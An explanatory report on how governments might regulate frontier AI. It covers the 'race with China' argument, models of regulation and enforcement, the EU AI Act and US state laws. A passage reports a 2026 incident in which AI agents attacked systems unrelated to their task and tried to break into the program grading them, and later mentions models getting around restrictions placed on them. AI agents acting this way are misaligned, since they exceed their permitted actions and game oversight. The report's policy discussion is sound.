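# Mandated or negotiated rules for advanced AI, and the risk of over-regulating in a race with rivals

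## What the dispute is about

"Frontier AI" usually refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and to the few companies that build them. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise case law or work through a long task on a computer without separate training for each job. In the United States the main builders are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (founded by Elon Musk and now part of SpaceX). Their nearest competitors are Chinese companies, including Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai, which makes GLM. Both publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so they cannot recall a model after releasing it.

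The dispute is over how governments should control the development of advanced AI. A legislature can impose rules without the companies' agreement, or officials can negotiate rules with them. Some argue that, under either approach, a country that restricts its own developers may lose its lead to a rival that does not. For American politicians, that rival is nearly always China.

### The harms that rules aim to prevent

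Most proposed rules for frontier AI aim to prevent harms large enough to reach people who never used the product. The most commonly raised are large cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, in which an AI system pursues something its operators did not want and they cannot stop or correct it. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, lists all three and adds serious economic disruption. As chief executive of Anthropic, Amodei knows the systems well and also has a commercial stake in how governments respond.

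Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its model Claude Mythos was very good at finding flaws in existing computer code, a skill that can be used to repair software or to carry out cyberattacks. Klare (2026) reports in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that Anthropic and the Trump administration at first tried to restrict access to the model. Experts soon concluded that other companies, including some in China, had the same capability or would have it shortly.

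The fear about biological weapons is that a model could guide someone without specialist training through work that normally requires years of laboratory experience. Amodei (2026) points out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that how real this danger is for a given model depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. This is the basic case for some kind of rule, since outsiders cannot know whether the safeguards work unless somebody checks.

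Amodei's main example of loss of control is a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to do, and tried to break into the program that graded their performance. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that in six to twelve months a more skilled swarm with the same tendencies might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a forecast, and others think the facts don't justify this much alarm. David Sacks, an investor and Trump adviser who had been the White House's "AI czar", told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear was "becoming a panic".

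### Who makes a rule, and how strict it is

Arguments about these rules tend to run two questions together. One is who makes the rule. The other is how much it demands.

Top-down regulation means rules that a legislature or agency sets and enforces, whether or not companies agree. Collaborative regulation means rules that government and companies work out together, ranging from voluntary pledges to codes backed by law. In co-regulation, which is towards the legal end of that range, the law sets the duty, industry helps write the detail, and a public body can enforce it. Under self-regulation, companies write and enforce their own rules and face no legal penalty for breaking them.

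These labels don't determine how strict a rule is. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a light law. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but no company needs the state's permission to train or release a model. A law that created an approval regime would be very demanding, because an agency would have to clear each new model before its release. Amodei has proposed that Congress write a speed limit into law, including a waiting period before a much stronger new model may be used to help build the next one.

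Voluntary arrangements vary just as much. The White House Accord of September 2026 is at the light end. Six companies promised internal controls and outside audits under the accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Anthropic made a much more demanding pledge earlier that month. It committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. They are to check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic also already applies a 14-day version of the proposed speed limit to itself, according to the commentator Michael Parekh (2026) in *AI*. These pledges require more of a company than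 SB 53 does, although no court would enforce them.

The dispute is also about whom a rule should cover. Many proposals set a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies, so that start-ups and universities are exempt. In the United States, people also disagree about whether the federal government or the states should make the rules. Under preemption, a federal law prevents states from making or enforcing their own rules on a subject. The Trump administration's July 2025 plan proposed withholding federal AI money from states with "burdensome" AI rules, but it stopped short of preemption and left states free to pass "prudent" ones.

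Keeping the two questions apart makes it easier to see what people object to. In September 2026, for example, Sacks argued that product liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes, should discipline AI developers in place of an approval regime. Sacks also told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down by themselves and to stop asking for anything in return, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Sacks was objecting to a certain kind of rule-maker. It is hard to read this as an objection to slowing down, because a month's delay is equally long whether a company chooses it or a statute requires it. Sacks may believe that companies would slow down more sensibly on their own than under an agency's orders.

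David Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but observes that Anthropic is currently winning that competition and sees no reason to let the industry police itself. This objection reflects a suspicion of regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators are shaped to serve the companies they are meant to govern. A large company can afford auditors and lawyers that a small one cannot, so a rule that burdens every company may still benefit the leader. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn this accusation.

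Leaving the matter to the companies also has a practical limit, because a pledge binds only those who make it, and a company that slows down alone loses business to its competitors. Amodei wants the frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He concedes that some forms of this coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, so even a slowdown that every company wanted might require government action.

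### The race claim and its premises

The race claim is the argument that strict domestic rules would let a rival country overtake, and that this would be worse than the harm the rules prevent. Politicians usually make it in a sentence. Written out, it needs four premises:

1. The rule delays domestic developers.
2. The delay is large compared with the lead.
3. The rival does not slow down too.
4. Being overtaken is worse than the harm that the rule averts.

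The race claim is always about a particular rule, and its strength may differ greatly between a duty to publish a document and a six-month ban on training. All four premises must hold for the claim to succeed against a rule, so rejecting any one of them is enough to answer it. The rule may still be bad for other reasons, such as its cost or its failure to improve safety.

The lead is the time a rival needs to match what the leading country's models can do today. Delay is how long a rule postpones a given level of AI capability, which may be much shorter than any test or waiting period in the rule. Suppose a law requires sixty days of testing before release, and a company would have spent forty days testing anyway. The law delays that release by twenty days, but it delays the company's progress by less if the engineers spend those days working on the next model. Suppose also, for illustration,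 that a country eight months ahead loses two months to a rule. If nothing else changes, it is still six months ahead.

The rival's conduct may well change, so the argument needs a separate premise about it. The rival might adopt similar rules for its own reasons, or agree to slow down if the leader does too. It might also be a fast follower, a competitor that advances mainly by copying or learning from the leader. Slowing the leader would then slow the follower too, because it would have less to copy, but a rival with its own ideas, chips and data would carry on.

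Each premise can be tested. Release dates and company records can show how long a rule delayed a model. Researchers can give Chinese and American models the same tests and measure how many months apart they reach the same scores. Beijing's past requirements for its own developers, and the way Chinese companies make their advances, are evidence about whether the rival would slow down. The comparison of harms is the hardest to test because neither harm has happened. Evidence can still inform parts of it, such as how likely a catastrophe is, how far the rule lowers that likelihood, and what the rival could do with a lead of a few months. The rest is a judgement about values, on which people with the same evidence may differ.

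### Who makes the claim, and who disputes it

Vice President JD Vance gave an early version of this argument at the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. He said excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit*, described the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. Vance also called the United States the leader in AI and said that "our administration plans to keep it that way", as quoted by VOA, the US government's broadcaster. The worry about killing an industry would apply even if no other country built AI, so Vance's argument is about a race only because he also wanted to keep the US lead.

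In July 2025, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) said that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and that to win it the country had to innovate faster than its competitors and dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers. *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that on June 8, 2026, Sacks, one of the three officials who signed the plan's introduction, warned that overregulation could lose the United States its lead of six to nine months over China. He had by then left his White House post.

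By then the administration's own practice had begun to shift. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary system in which developers submit their most advanced models for government review before release. Klare attributes the change partly to evidence of AI models getting around the restrictions people had put on them. On September 13, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump still appealed to the race, answering that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there "because whoever wins AI wins" (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that some regulation was necessary, without giving specifics, and added that winning would itself help to deal with the risks. If he is right, the harms of falling behind include being less able to protect against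 dangerous AI.

These speakers do not all have the same race in mind. Sacks measures it in months of lead. The Action Plan says that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards, which makes the race about how many people and countries use American technology. Jensen Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that America "must win the global AI competition" and argued that the world's AI infrastructure should be built on American technology. Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips for that infrastructure. A safety rule that delays the strongest new model by a month might matter a great deal in the race Sacks describes and hardly at all in the others.

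People who accept the race claim still disagree about the size of the lead. In a 2026 commentary, *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that new open models from Moonshot and Z.ai showed that China had "nearly caught up". If that is right, almost any delay is large compared with the lead.

Several prominent people accept part of the argument. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" but also wanted to keep the American edge over China, and called losing it a national security threat. Amodei agrees that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and rejects a pause in development as infeasible and undesirable. But Amodei disputes that slowing down must mean losing the lead, because companies in democratic countries can slow down together without losing ground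 to one another while export controls on advanced chips hold China back. Amodei would also have Washington seek an understanding with Beijing on safety. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that by December 2, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had all asked for strict limits on the same day.

Others give the race less weight. Hakeem Jeffries, who led the House Democrats, called in September for decisive action to slow AI development and protect the American people. Karpf thinks a race for customers and investors among barely regulated companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes, and that nothing about AI's future is inevitable. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a public movement called Team Human, which responds to the race argument by demanding an international agreement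 to slow AI down, including among rivals.

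## Choosing who writes a rule and who enforces it

Frontier AI companies know far more about their models than any official does, and the models change faster than statutes. Officials who write rules without the companies' help are therefore likely to get details wrong, or to write rules that fit only models that are obsolete a year later. But companies that help write a rule have an interest in keeping it weak, since required tests cost money and can delay releases.

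Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023) describes this as two deficits. Governments have a technical deficit because legislatures and agencies struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly. Leaving that work to industry creates a democratic deficit, because much of it involves value judgments, such as how much risk to accept for a given benefit, and voters cannot remove the people who make those choices. Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark is at Anthropic, which any such rules would cover.

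Scholars of regulation have described several ways to divide the work between government and companies, drawing mostly on older industries such as food, chemicals and pharmaceuticals. These arrangements differ in who writes the standard, who checks that companies meet it and what happens to those that don't.

### Rules that government writes

Under a prescriptive rule, also called command-and-control, the government tells companies what steps to take or what equipment to use, inspects them, and punishes those that don't comply. China's technical standard for generative AI, for example, requires a developer to keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 questions for checking what its model generates. The developer also needs two test sets of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer.

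A company can easily tell whether it has complied with such a rule, and so can an inspector, who only has to count. However, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) point out in *Management-Based Regulation* that prescriptive rules tend to demand too much in some places and too little in others, and leave companies no reason to look for a better method. An AI developer can also train a model to do well on a fixed set of questions without making it much safer.

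A performance standard specifies a result and leaves the method to the company. The government still writes the standard and punishes companies that miss it, but its inspectors measure the result. The Chinese standard also includes this type of rule. It requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Hadfield and Clark note that nobody yet knows how these requirements affect the quality and cost of the systems.

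Economists tend to like performance standards because they let each company find the cheapest way to comply. These standards fail when government cannot measure the result at a reasonable cost, which is a serious problem for the worst AI harms. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A regulator has to act before an incident of that size happens, so it must measure something else, such as a test score. The standard then works only as well as the score predicts the danger.

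### Rules that companies write for themselves, with the law behind them

Coglianese and Lazer suggest choosing between these approaches based on how cheaply government can measure results and how much companies differ from one another and change over time. A performance standard works better when measurement is cheap, and a prescriptive rule works better when companies are similar and their technology is stable. Frontier AI suits neither well, because its results are expensive to measure and its methods change quickly. Its few developers work in broadly similar ways, but a rule written around this year's methods may not fit next year's.

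For cases like this, Coglianese and Lazer make a theoretical argument for management-based regulation, in which the law requires a company to study its own hazards and plan how to control them. American food safety rules work this way. Federal inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which is a poor way to find microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry companies to identify every point in production where they could control a hazard, set their own limit for each point, monitor it and keep records. The department doesn't approve the plan in advance, but it can read the records, take its own samples and find a company in violation if the plan is inadequate. California's requirement that frontier developers publish safety frameworks is a similar kind of rule.

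Requiring a company to write its own plan for managing risks puts decisions with the people who know most about those risks, and it makes the company look for problems it would otherwise not have paid to find. The usual danger is that the company doesn't carry out the plan. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, for instance, required companies to plan how to use less of them but did not require them to carry out the plans.

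Coglianese and Lazer's model of the company's decision helps explain when this happens. The company first decides whether to plan, weighing the cost of planning and what it expects to gain or lose by acting on the plan against the expected penalty for having no plan. Once it has planned, it knows the actual payoff from carrying out the plan, *M*, which may be negative. It compares this with *P*₂, the expected penalty for not carrying out the plan. A company that cares only about money carries out the plan if *M* > −*P*₂.

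Suppose a developer finds a danger in its own review, and fixing it would delay a release at a cost of $50 million. If the fine for ignoring the review is $10 million and the chance of getting caught is one in two, the expected fine, *P*₂, is $5 million, and the developer releases on schedule. To change that decision, the regulator would have to raise the fine above $100 million, or both catch offenders much more often and raise the fine.

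Enforced self-regulation gives government more control over the plan. *Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) proposed that each company write its own rules and submit them to an agency, which would approve them or send them back if they were too weak. The public could comment before the agency decided. The company's own compliance staff would do most of the inspecting, and government inspectors would check that those staff were independent and tough enough. Breaking the approved rules would be an offence, just as if government had written them.

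One argument for this is that government inspectors can cover so little. In 1968 a self-regulatory body for American securities dealers inspected 45% of its members. The following year the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) inspected 5.5% of the dealers who weren't members. At one Australian drug plant that Braithwaite visited, the parent company sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and staff knew when to expect the visit. Company inspectors also knew the products better and could demand answers that employees would not volunteer to an official.

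Braithwaite acknowledged that company lawyers would spend longer on the rules than any official could, and that some loopholes would get through. Executives could also put pressure on compliance staff through budgets, travel approvals or even office assignments. To counter this, Braithwaite would make it a crime for a compliance director not to report that management had overruled the compliance team. Such a law would give an AI company's head of safety a strong reason to report being overruled, but perhaps also a strong reason to avoid putting a firm recommendation in writing.

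Enforced self-regulation is a form of co-regulation in which each company has its own rules. A more familiar form applies one code or set of standards to the whole industry. The most common example in the American debate is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that oversees securities brokers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in the summer of 2026, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea.

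A common code draws on industry's knowledge and, unlike a pledge, can bind every company. How well it works depends on the public body behind it. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) write in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that FINRA works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress and is supervised by the SEC. Even so, the advocacy group Better Markets sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately.

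Industry bodies may also end up settling questions that aren't technical. Hadfield and Clark contrast the safety standards for steam boilers that a private institute developed in 1836 with a 2021 international standards document on bias in AI. Everyone agreed that riverboat boilers should not explode, but people disagree about what counts as unfair treatment, a question that courts and elected legislatures decide in other areas of life. Rules on dangerous AI fall somewhere between the two. Few people want a model to help shut down a hospital, but people may disagree about how low the risk must be before a company can release the model.

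### Private regulators and pledges

Hadfield and Clark's own proposal, which they first made for AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* in December 2019, is an industry of licensed private regulators. Government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private organisations that can show their methods achieve it. Each AI company must hire one, which writes the detailed requirements, checks the company and can fine it. Government audits the private regulators and can suspend or revoke the licence of any that gets poor results.

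Private regulators are meant to compete on cost and convenience, while their licences require them all to meet the same public goal. Hadfield and Clark hope the prospect of profit will draw investors and engineers into building better tools for testing AI, which they don't expect government to do well. In their example, which concerns biological weapons, government would announce a date by which every frontier developer had to hire a licensed testing company. A group of experts would then judge licence applicants on whether their tests justified high confidence that a model would not help non-state actors make such weapons. The group would re-examine licence holders often and make its criteria more specific as it learned.

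The main risk is that a private regulator, which sells its services to the companies it is supposed to control, may win business by being lenient. Government therefore still needs capable officials who can notice this and are willing to revoke licences. Hadfield and Clark concede that it will be hard to sustain several competing regulators if only two or three companies develop a type of AI. The United States has only a few more frontier AI developers than that, so losing one large customer could ruin a private regulator, which gives the customer a lot of influence.

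Several recent laws and bills use part of this idea. Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and California will begin designating private organisations to verify AI risks. Auditors usually have a narrower role than Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, which would also write requirements and collect fines.

Under pure self-regulation, a company that breaks the rules risks only bad publicity or lost customers. Self-regulation is quick to set up and can go further than any law that would pass. It can work when safety benefits the company. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a company will plan and act without a legal mandate if it expects the benefits to exceed the cost of planning and then finds the plan worth carrying out. Many European companies followed voluntary official guidelines on environmental management, partly because waste costs money.

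Braithwaite's experience of corporate compliance suggests that a voluntary programme will prevent violations that cost the company money or make no financial difference. It may even prevent some that are profitable in the short term, for the sake of employees' commitment to the rules. Managers will commonly ignore its advice against other profitable violations, which would often include skipping a safety test that would delay an AI company's most important product of the year.

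### Penalties that a regulator can use

Every option except pure self-regulation needs a credible penalty. *The Benign Big Gun*, a chapter of Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, argues that a regulator should have a range of penalties, arranged in an "enforcement pyramid". At the base, where most activity takes place, officials try to persuade a company to comply. If this fails, they send a warning letter, then impose a civil fine, prosecute, suspend the company's licence or shut a plant, and finally revoke the licence.

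The regulator moves up the pyramid in response to the company's behaviour and forgives the company when it starts to comply. Persuasion comes first because many managers want to obey the law, and because employees tell a friendly inspector things they would hide from a hostile one. But persuasion works better when the company knows what will follow if it refuses.

Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a regulator whose only power is to close a business is weak, because using that power for an ordinary offence would be politically impossible. A study of 96 Australian agencies found that some had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. This fits the theory, although the study could not show whether those agencies achieved more than others.

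The US government has already used a drastic penalty, close to the top of the pyramid, on an AI company. In June 2026, as Ramzanali and Lenhart recount, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's latest models, and the company had to withdraw them from public use. The department lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. An agency with the statutory power to demand a further test or impose a fine could have tried those first.

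Ayres and Braithwaite apply the same reasoning to whole industries. Government begins with self-regulation but makes clear that if this fails, it will move to enforced self-regulation, and then to command-and-control rules with punishments that become harder to avoid. On this view, the threat of a law helps voluntary agreements work, so a government that promises never to legislate weakens the agreements it prefers. In *Responsive regulation*, a later summary, Braithwaite also warns that money will corrupt the relationship between state and business unless a third party takes part. In the original work this was often a trade union, and for AI it might be an embedded evaluator.

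Some of this suits frontier AI well, because the same few companies deal with government repeatedly and so have reason to protect their reputations. But starting gently assumes that society can tolerate the first breach. That assumption is reasonable for a late report, and much less so for the release of a dangerous open-weight model, because a later penalty can't undo the release. In that case a regulator would need the power to act before the breach.

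### One requirement written five ways

The practical differences are easier to see in a single rule, such as one requiring a developer to test a model for dangerous hacking ability before release. The wording and figures here are illustrative.

| Form | What the rule might require | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive rule | Run the agency's 500 hacking tasks ten times each, with a listed set of tools, and file the results before release. | Whether the company ran every task, with the right tools, before the release date. |
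| Performance standard | With its safeguards on, the model must not enable a novice to break into more than 2% of the agency's test systems. | The result itself, by repeating the trial on the finished model. |
| Management duty | Identify how the model could help attackers, choose tests and limits, follow the plan and keep records. | Whether the plan covers the required subjects and the records show that staff followed it. Whether the tests were any good is a matter of judgement. |
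| Negotiated code | Use the tests and limits that the companies and the agency have agreed, or show that an alternative is as good. The agency can enforce the code. | The company's results against the code, and its reasons for any departure. |
| Pledge | The company promises publicly to test for dangerous hacking ability before release. | Nothing by right. Outsiders can compare the promise with whatever the company publishes. |

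The prescriptive rule is the easiest to check and probably the easiest to satisfy without reducing the danger. If attackers start using large teams of AI agents and the 500 tasks involve only one agent, a company can comply fully and learn nothing about the new threat. The performance standard comes closer to measuring what people care about, but the score depends on how hard the testers try. A developer that wants a low score has little reason to look for the prompts and tools that bring out a model's full ability, so the agency would need its own skilled testers or an independent company to run the tests.

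Under the management duty, the developer's engineers can add a test for teams of agents as soon as they see the need. An inspector can confirm that the engineers followed their plan, but would need nearly as much expertise as they have to judge that the plan was poor. The negotiated code makes results comparable between companies, but its limits will probably be ones the companies already expect to meet, unless the agency can credibly threaten to set its own. The company could put anything in its pledge, including a stricter test than the other four, but could also drop the pledge the week before a release.

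These forms can be combined. A law could impose the management duty and let an agency add a small set of compulsory tests, which it changes often and does not publish in advance. The company would supply most of the knowledge, but the agency would have some evidence from outside the company. Licensed testing firms could run the compulsory tests if the agency lacked the staff.

All five versions have the same gap because they require testing only "before release". A company might use a model internally for months before selling it, and a model that can hack could do harm from inside the company. The drafter would have to require testing before internal use as well, whichever version they chose.

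### Whether to create a new agency

Every version except the pledge needs someone in government who can understand the results and act on them. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency for this. They argue that the United States has built up "regulatory debt" by stretching laws written for other purposes to cover new technology, citing the use of export controls against Anthropic as an example. Their agency would enforce safety testing and transparency. It would also promote competition and protect personal data, because AI companies depend on cloud computing, search engines and other markets that Congress never properly regulated.

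The proposals before Congress are mostly narrower. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and external use, while the other two rely on independent verification organisations. MONITOR would require a licence before any release of an advanced model. FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards.

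Supporters of a new agency can also argue that the federal government already controls AI releases, but without clear rules. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the Trump administration's testing arrangement is "voluntary" in name only and is becoming a licensing system that Congress never authorised. If so, a statute could make that control more predictable for companies as well as stricter.

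In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) favours a light-touch approach, with limited rules that address core concerns without sacrificing innovation, and adds that President Trump could veto anything heavier. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. One concern is that an agency with approval powers would tend to be slow, because officials take the blame for a dangerous model they let through, while few people notice a useful one that arrives three months late.

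Hadfield and Clark also think that even if government managed to hire top engineers, those engineers would lack the incentives and support to invent new testing methods. This is a good argument against having an agency develop every test itself, but a weaker one against having an agency at all, since their own scheme needs officials skilled enough to judge the private regulators.

The usual light-touch alternative is liability, which Sacks favours. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, and no official has to approve anything. Coglianese and Lazer observe that liability alone is sometimes too weak to make companies act in society's interest. The largest AI harms look like such a case, because a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets. The case for liability in place of an approval regime is much stronger for smaller harms, which a company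 can pay for and a court can trace.

*A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) takes a position between the two camps. Baird thinks Congress is not yet ready to decide government's role, and proposes a bipartisan commission to work it out quickly, like those that followed the end of the Cold War and the attacks of September 11, 2001. Baird would introduce some measures, including embedded independent reviewers, without waiting for the commission. Even a bill that passed at once might take a long time to have much effect. The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem.

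## Setting rules by law

The European Union and the American states of California, New York and Illinois have binding laws on frontier AI. These laws mainly require developers to study the risks of their models, tell the public or an agency what they find, and report serious incidents. None requires a company to get official approval before training or releasing a model. Congress has passed no equivalent, and its members disagree about how strict a federal law should be and whether it should replace the state laws.

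### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act has one set of rules for AI in sensitive uses, such as hiring, and another for general-purpose models. The rules for models have applied since August 2, 2025. They cover any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A Chinese developer that offers its model in Europe therefore has the same duties as an American one. This limits how much the Act can advantage one side in a race, although it does not cover models never offered in Europe.

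Every provider must keep technical documentation, give businesses that build on its model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of free and open-source models can skip some of the documentation unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

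artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of *Article 55* lists the extra duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must test the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user might, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its computers against hackers. A company can show that it complies by following an EU code of practice or by persuading the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

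The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when these duties begin. A company has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training starts, because companies plan their computing use in advance. Training can continue in the meantime. The company may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it has to meet the extra duties until the Commission agrees. Its safeguards are not grounds for an exemption, which seems right because the duties exist partly to find out whether the safeguards work.

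Only the European Commission can enforce the rules for models, through its AI Office. Businesses that build on a model can complain to the office about the model's provider. *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay up to €600 million. The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

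The Commission could not fine anyone under the model rules until August 2, 2026, a year after the duties began. Models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In its guidelines, the Commission also promises patience and invites companies that expect difficulties to contact the AI Office early. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend this kind of gentle start, but it is still unclear whether the Commission would use its heavier powers against a large American company.

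The Act also has a gap around internal use, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before putting them on the market. Once a company plans to sell a model, its duties to manage systemic risk extend back to the start of the main training run. But a developer that kept its strongest model in-house to help build the next one could still avoid much of the law.

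### What Europe postponed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its supporters spoke of "simplification" and "protecting Europe's competitiveness" (quoted in Raposo 2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*). Opponents of American regulation can cite the amendment as a sign that even Europe thinks it went too far.

The postponement, however, applies to the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps to decide who gets a loan. Those rules were due in August 2026 and will now start on December 2, 2027. The rules for AI inside regulated products, such as surgical robots, moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The dates for frontier developers' duties did not change. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendment, notes that the EU did not roll back anything already in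 force.

The amendment made the Act stricter in some respects. It banned AI tools that make non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. It also made the AI Office solely responsible for overseeing AI systems built on the provider's own model, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. A company that sells both a model and a chatbot based on it therefore deals with one regulator for both.

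Late technical standards for high-risk systems also contributed to the delay, alongside competitiveness, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026. Under the law, a company that follows a published standard is presumed to comply, so without standards companies would have had to work out for themselves what the law required.

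Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only delay the problem. If so, companies will face much the same costs in 2027, less whatever the standards save them. The episode is weak evidence about the cost of frontier rules, but it shows what can happen when a legislature sets a start date before anyone has written the technical detail. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, which makes the code of practice more important.

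### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 places its fullest duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a general safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, so the law covers some dangers that arise before release. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

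The state's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer fails to follow its own framework. This makes a company's published promises enforceable, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep them vague. The fine is small, at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company it applies to, and a company would sometimes lose more by postponing a release for a day. A company might worry more about the damage a lawsuit would do to its reputation.

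New York's RAISE Act, which also uses a revenue test of $500 million, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An office within the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that registration had opened.

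Illinois's SB 315 starts at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits could matter more than the reporting duties, because only someone with access to a company can check whether its staff followed its published framework.

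Of the three laws, only California's could have led to a penalty during 2026, because the other two had not taken effect. None of them should delay a model much, because a company can usually prepare its reports while engineers finish the model.

### How a compute threshold works

Each of these laws needs a way to separate frontier models from the thousands of others. Legislators have mostly used the amount of computation in training, which developers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, or ten million billion billion operations, and the American states' threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

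Computation has practical advantages as a trigger. A company can estimate it before training, when nobody can yet test the model, and most developers can see from a single number that the law does not apply to them. More computation has also tended to produce more capable models, but the Commission's guidelines call computation "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

The guidelines give two ways to estimate the total, *C*. A company can estimate it from its hardware as *C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*, where *N* is the number of chips, *L* is the training time in seconds, *H* is each chip's peak number of operations per second, and *U* is the share of that peak the chips achieve. For many language models, the company can instead use *C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 200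 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold and well below California's.

The answer also depends on which work a company has to count. In principle, the guidelines count everything that contributes to a model's abilities, with some important exceptions.

| Counts towards the EU's 10²⁵ | Does not have to count |
|---|---|
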